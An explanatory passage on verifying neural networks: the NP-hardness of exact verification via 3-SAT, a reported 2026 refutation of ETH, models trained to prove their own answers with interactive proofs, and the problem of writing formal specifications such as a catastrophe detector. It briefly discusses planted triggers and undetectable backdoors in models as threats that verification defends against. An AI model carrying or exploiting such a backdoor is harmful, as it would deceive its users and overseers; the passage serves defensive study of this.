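The puzzle, 3-SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". With true written as 1 and false as 0, this clause fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1, so the unit max(0, c − a − b) equals 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. Adding up one such unit per clause gives the number of failed clauses. Two more units per variable detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some allowed input brings the count to zero, and a verifier can be used to check whether such an input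 exists.

A verifier that always answered correctly in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and with it every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. No one knows whether any algorithm can do this, which is the P versus NP question. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so a particular trained network isn't necessarily hard to verify, and developers can train networks to make verification easier. NP-hardness also doesn't restrict verifiers that may answer "unknown".

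Anyone can confirm a bad input by running the network on it once, but nobody knows a general way to write a short, quickly checkable proof that no bad input exists.

Until recently, researchers often assumed something stronger than P ≠ NP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes time at least 2^(cn). In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic released its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial factor times

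2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn for every positive c. This also refutes SETH, the strong version of the hypothesis. Ryan O'Donnell, whose textbook supplied the Fourier facts used earlier, and others posted simpler proofs within days. Cook (2026) reported another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

The puzzle encoding uses one network input per variable, so under ETH it implied that exact verification takes time exponential in the number of inputs in the worst case. That conclusion has lost its support but could still be true, as Fortnow notes of such results in general. Exact verification remains NP-hard, because the proof never used ETH and the new algorithm still takes more than polynomial time. The query bound at the start of this section is unaffected because it assumed no hypothesis. The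 cryptographic assumptions behind undetectable backdoors also stand, since they concern polynomial-time attacks.

For now, the algorithm has no practical effect on verification. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it is plain exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes any formula that could fit in a computer's memory. Translating a network into a formula would also add many variables, the same obstacle that keeps the algorithm from solving problems such as the traveling salesman faster.

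### Making the model prove each answer

A user with one question needs only a proof that the answer to it is correct, not a proof about every input. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to supply such a proof. The paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

Their method uses an interactive proof, in which a simple, trusted program called the verifier (here a checker of answers, not of networks) questions an untrusted prover and then accepts or rejects. A person writes the verifier for one task and proves two facts about it:

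- Completeness: for every input, an honest prover can convince the verifier of the correct answer.
- Soundness: for every input and every wrong answer, no prover can convince the verifier with probability above a small number s, however much computing power it has.

A model is β-self-proving if it gives an answer and convinces the verifier with probability at least β on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. The β guarantee is therefore an average over that distribution, while soundness holds for every input.

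They tested this on the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 30 and 42, the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair of integers 3 and −2, which satisfy 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of 30 and 42 must divide the left side, so it must divide 6 and cannot be larger than 6. A wrong answer never passes, so s = 0.

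The model was a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters. It learned to produce proofs by training on accepted ones, and "annotated" training added intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm. Another method rewarded the model whenever the verifier accepted its proof. The test used 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
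| Accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Accepted proofs, then rewards from the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated proofs | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Training with rewards took four million steps, compared with 100,000 for the other two methods. Learning to prove answers reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. With annotated training, the user gets no accepted answer on 4% of pairs, including some where the model gave the right answer with an incorrect proof.

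In return, the user no longer depends on the input distribution. If the inputs shift, or someone has planted a trigger, the model may fail to prove its answers, but it cannot get a wrong one accepted. An attacker can still prevent the model from producing an accepted answer. If the controller's answer were rejected when all 20 alarms sounded, the chemical plant would need another way to decide what to do.

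Every yes/no question that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof. In principle, this includes whether any of a network's 2^n binary inputs is bad. However, the honest prover might need exponential time, and Amit and colleagues have so far trained models for only one task. Each new task requires a separate model.

The guarantee also depends on the checker following its program exactly, so no soundness theorem applies when the checker is a tired person or a second neural network. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that most work on verifying model outputs either uses verification for training or assumes that the checker is correct.

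### Writing down what to prove

Both kinds of proof need a formal specification, which states exactly which outputs are acceptable for each input. Some tasks already have one. The greatest common divisor has a definition, a sorted list is easy to recognize, and a proof checker such as Lean can test a mathematical proof. Engineers can often state limits on physical quantities. For example, a power-grid model must not predict a current above what a line can carry, and a controller must keep a vehicle within a set of safe states.

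Other specifications compare outputs with each other. An image classifier should keep its label when the image changes slightly, and a model that estimates how many database records match a query should not lower its estimate when the query becomes broader. An auditor could also use a verifier to prove that a model agrees at every input with a trusted model, or with the sign of the sum of a short list of Fourier terms. Proving agreement with the Fourier sum would give the same guarantee as an L2 error below 2^(−n). These comparisons require no definition of harm, but the auditor must still be able to tell whether the trusted model or the list is acceptable.

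"Harmful" has no such definition, and the competition's language task shows what people prove instead. The task uses two sets of sentences, one of questions about whether a chatbot is human and one of medical queries. A language model converts each sentence and several rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers. The verifier must then prove that a small classifier gives the right label everywhere in the smallest box that contains those lists. The proof covers the classifier but not the language model that produces its inputs. A new rewording can fall outside the box, and a point inside it need not correspond to a sentence with the same meaning.

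The same gap appears in *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), which studies small attention blocks that are attached to language models and answer yes/no questions about chains of statements. All 23 blocks that learned the task provably never answer yes when the correct answer is no, for text of any length, and Lean has checked nine of the proofs. The check also rejected a block that had been right on all 3,000 random tests, because the tests let it run for longer than it does in use. But the proofs take the block's input bits as given, and the language model's accuracy in turning text into those bits still has to be measured.

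A program could instead define harm. If C is the Alignment Research Center's catastrophe detector and M is an assistant, the specification would be C(M(x)) = 0 for every input x. This statement is mathematically precise, and proving it would rule out rare inputs that trigger harm, but only harm that C detects. If C is a neural network, its errors on rare inputs become part of the specification.
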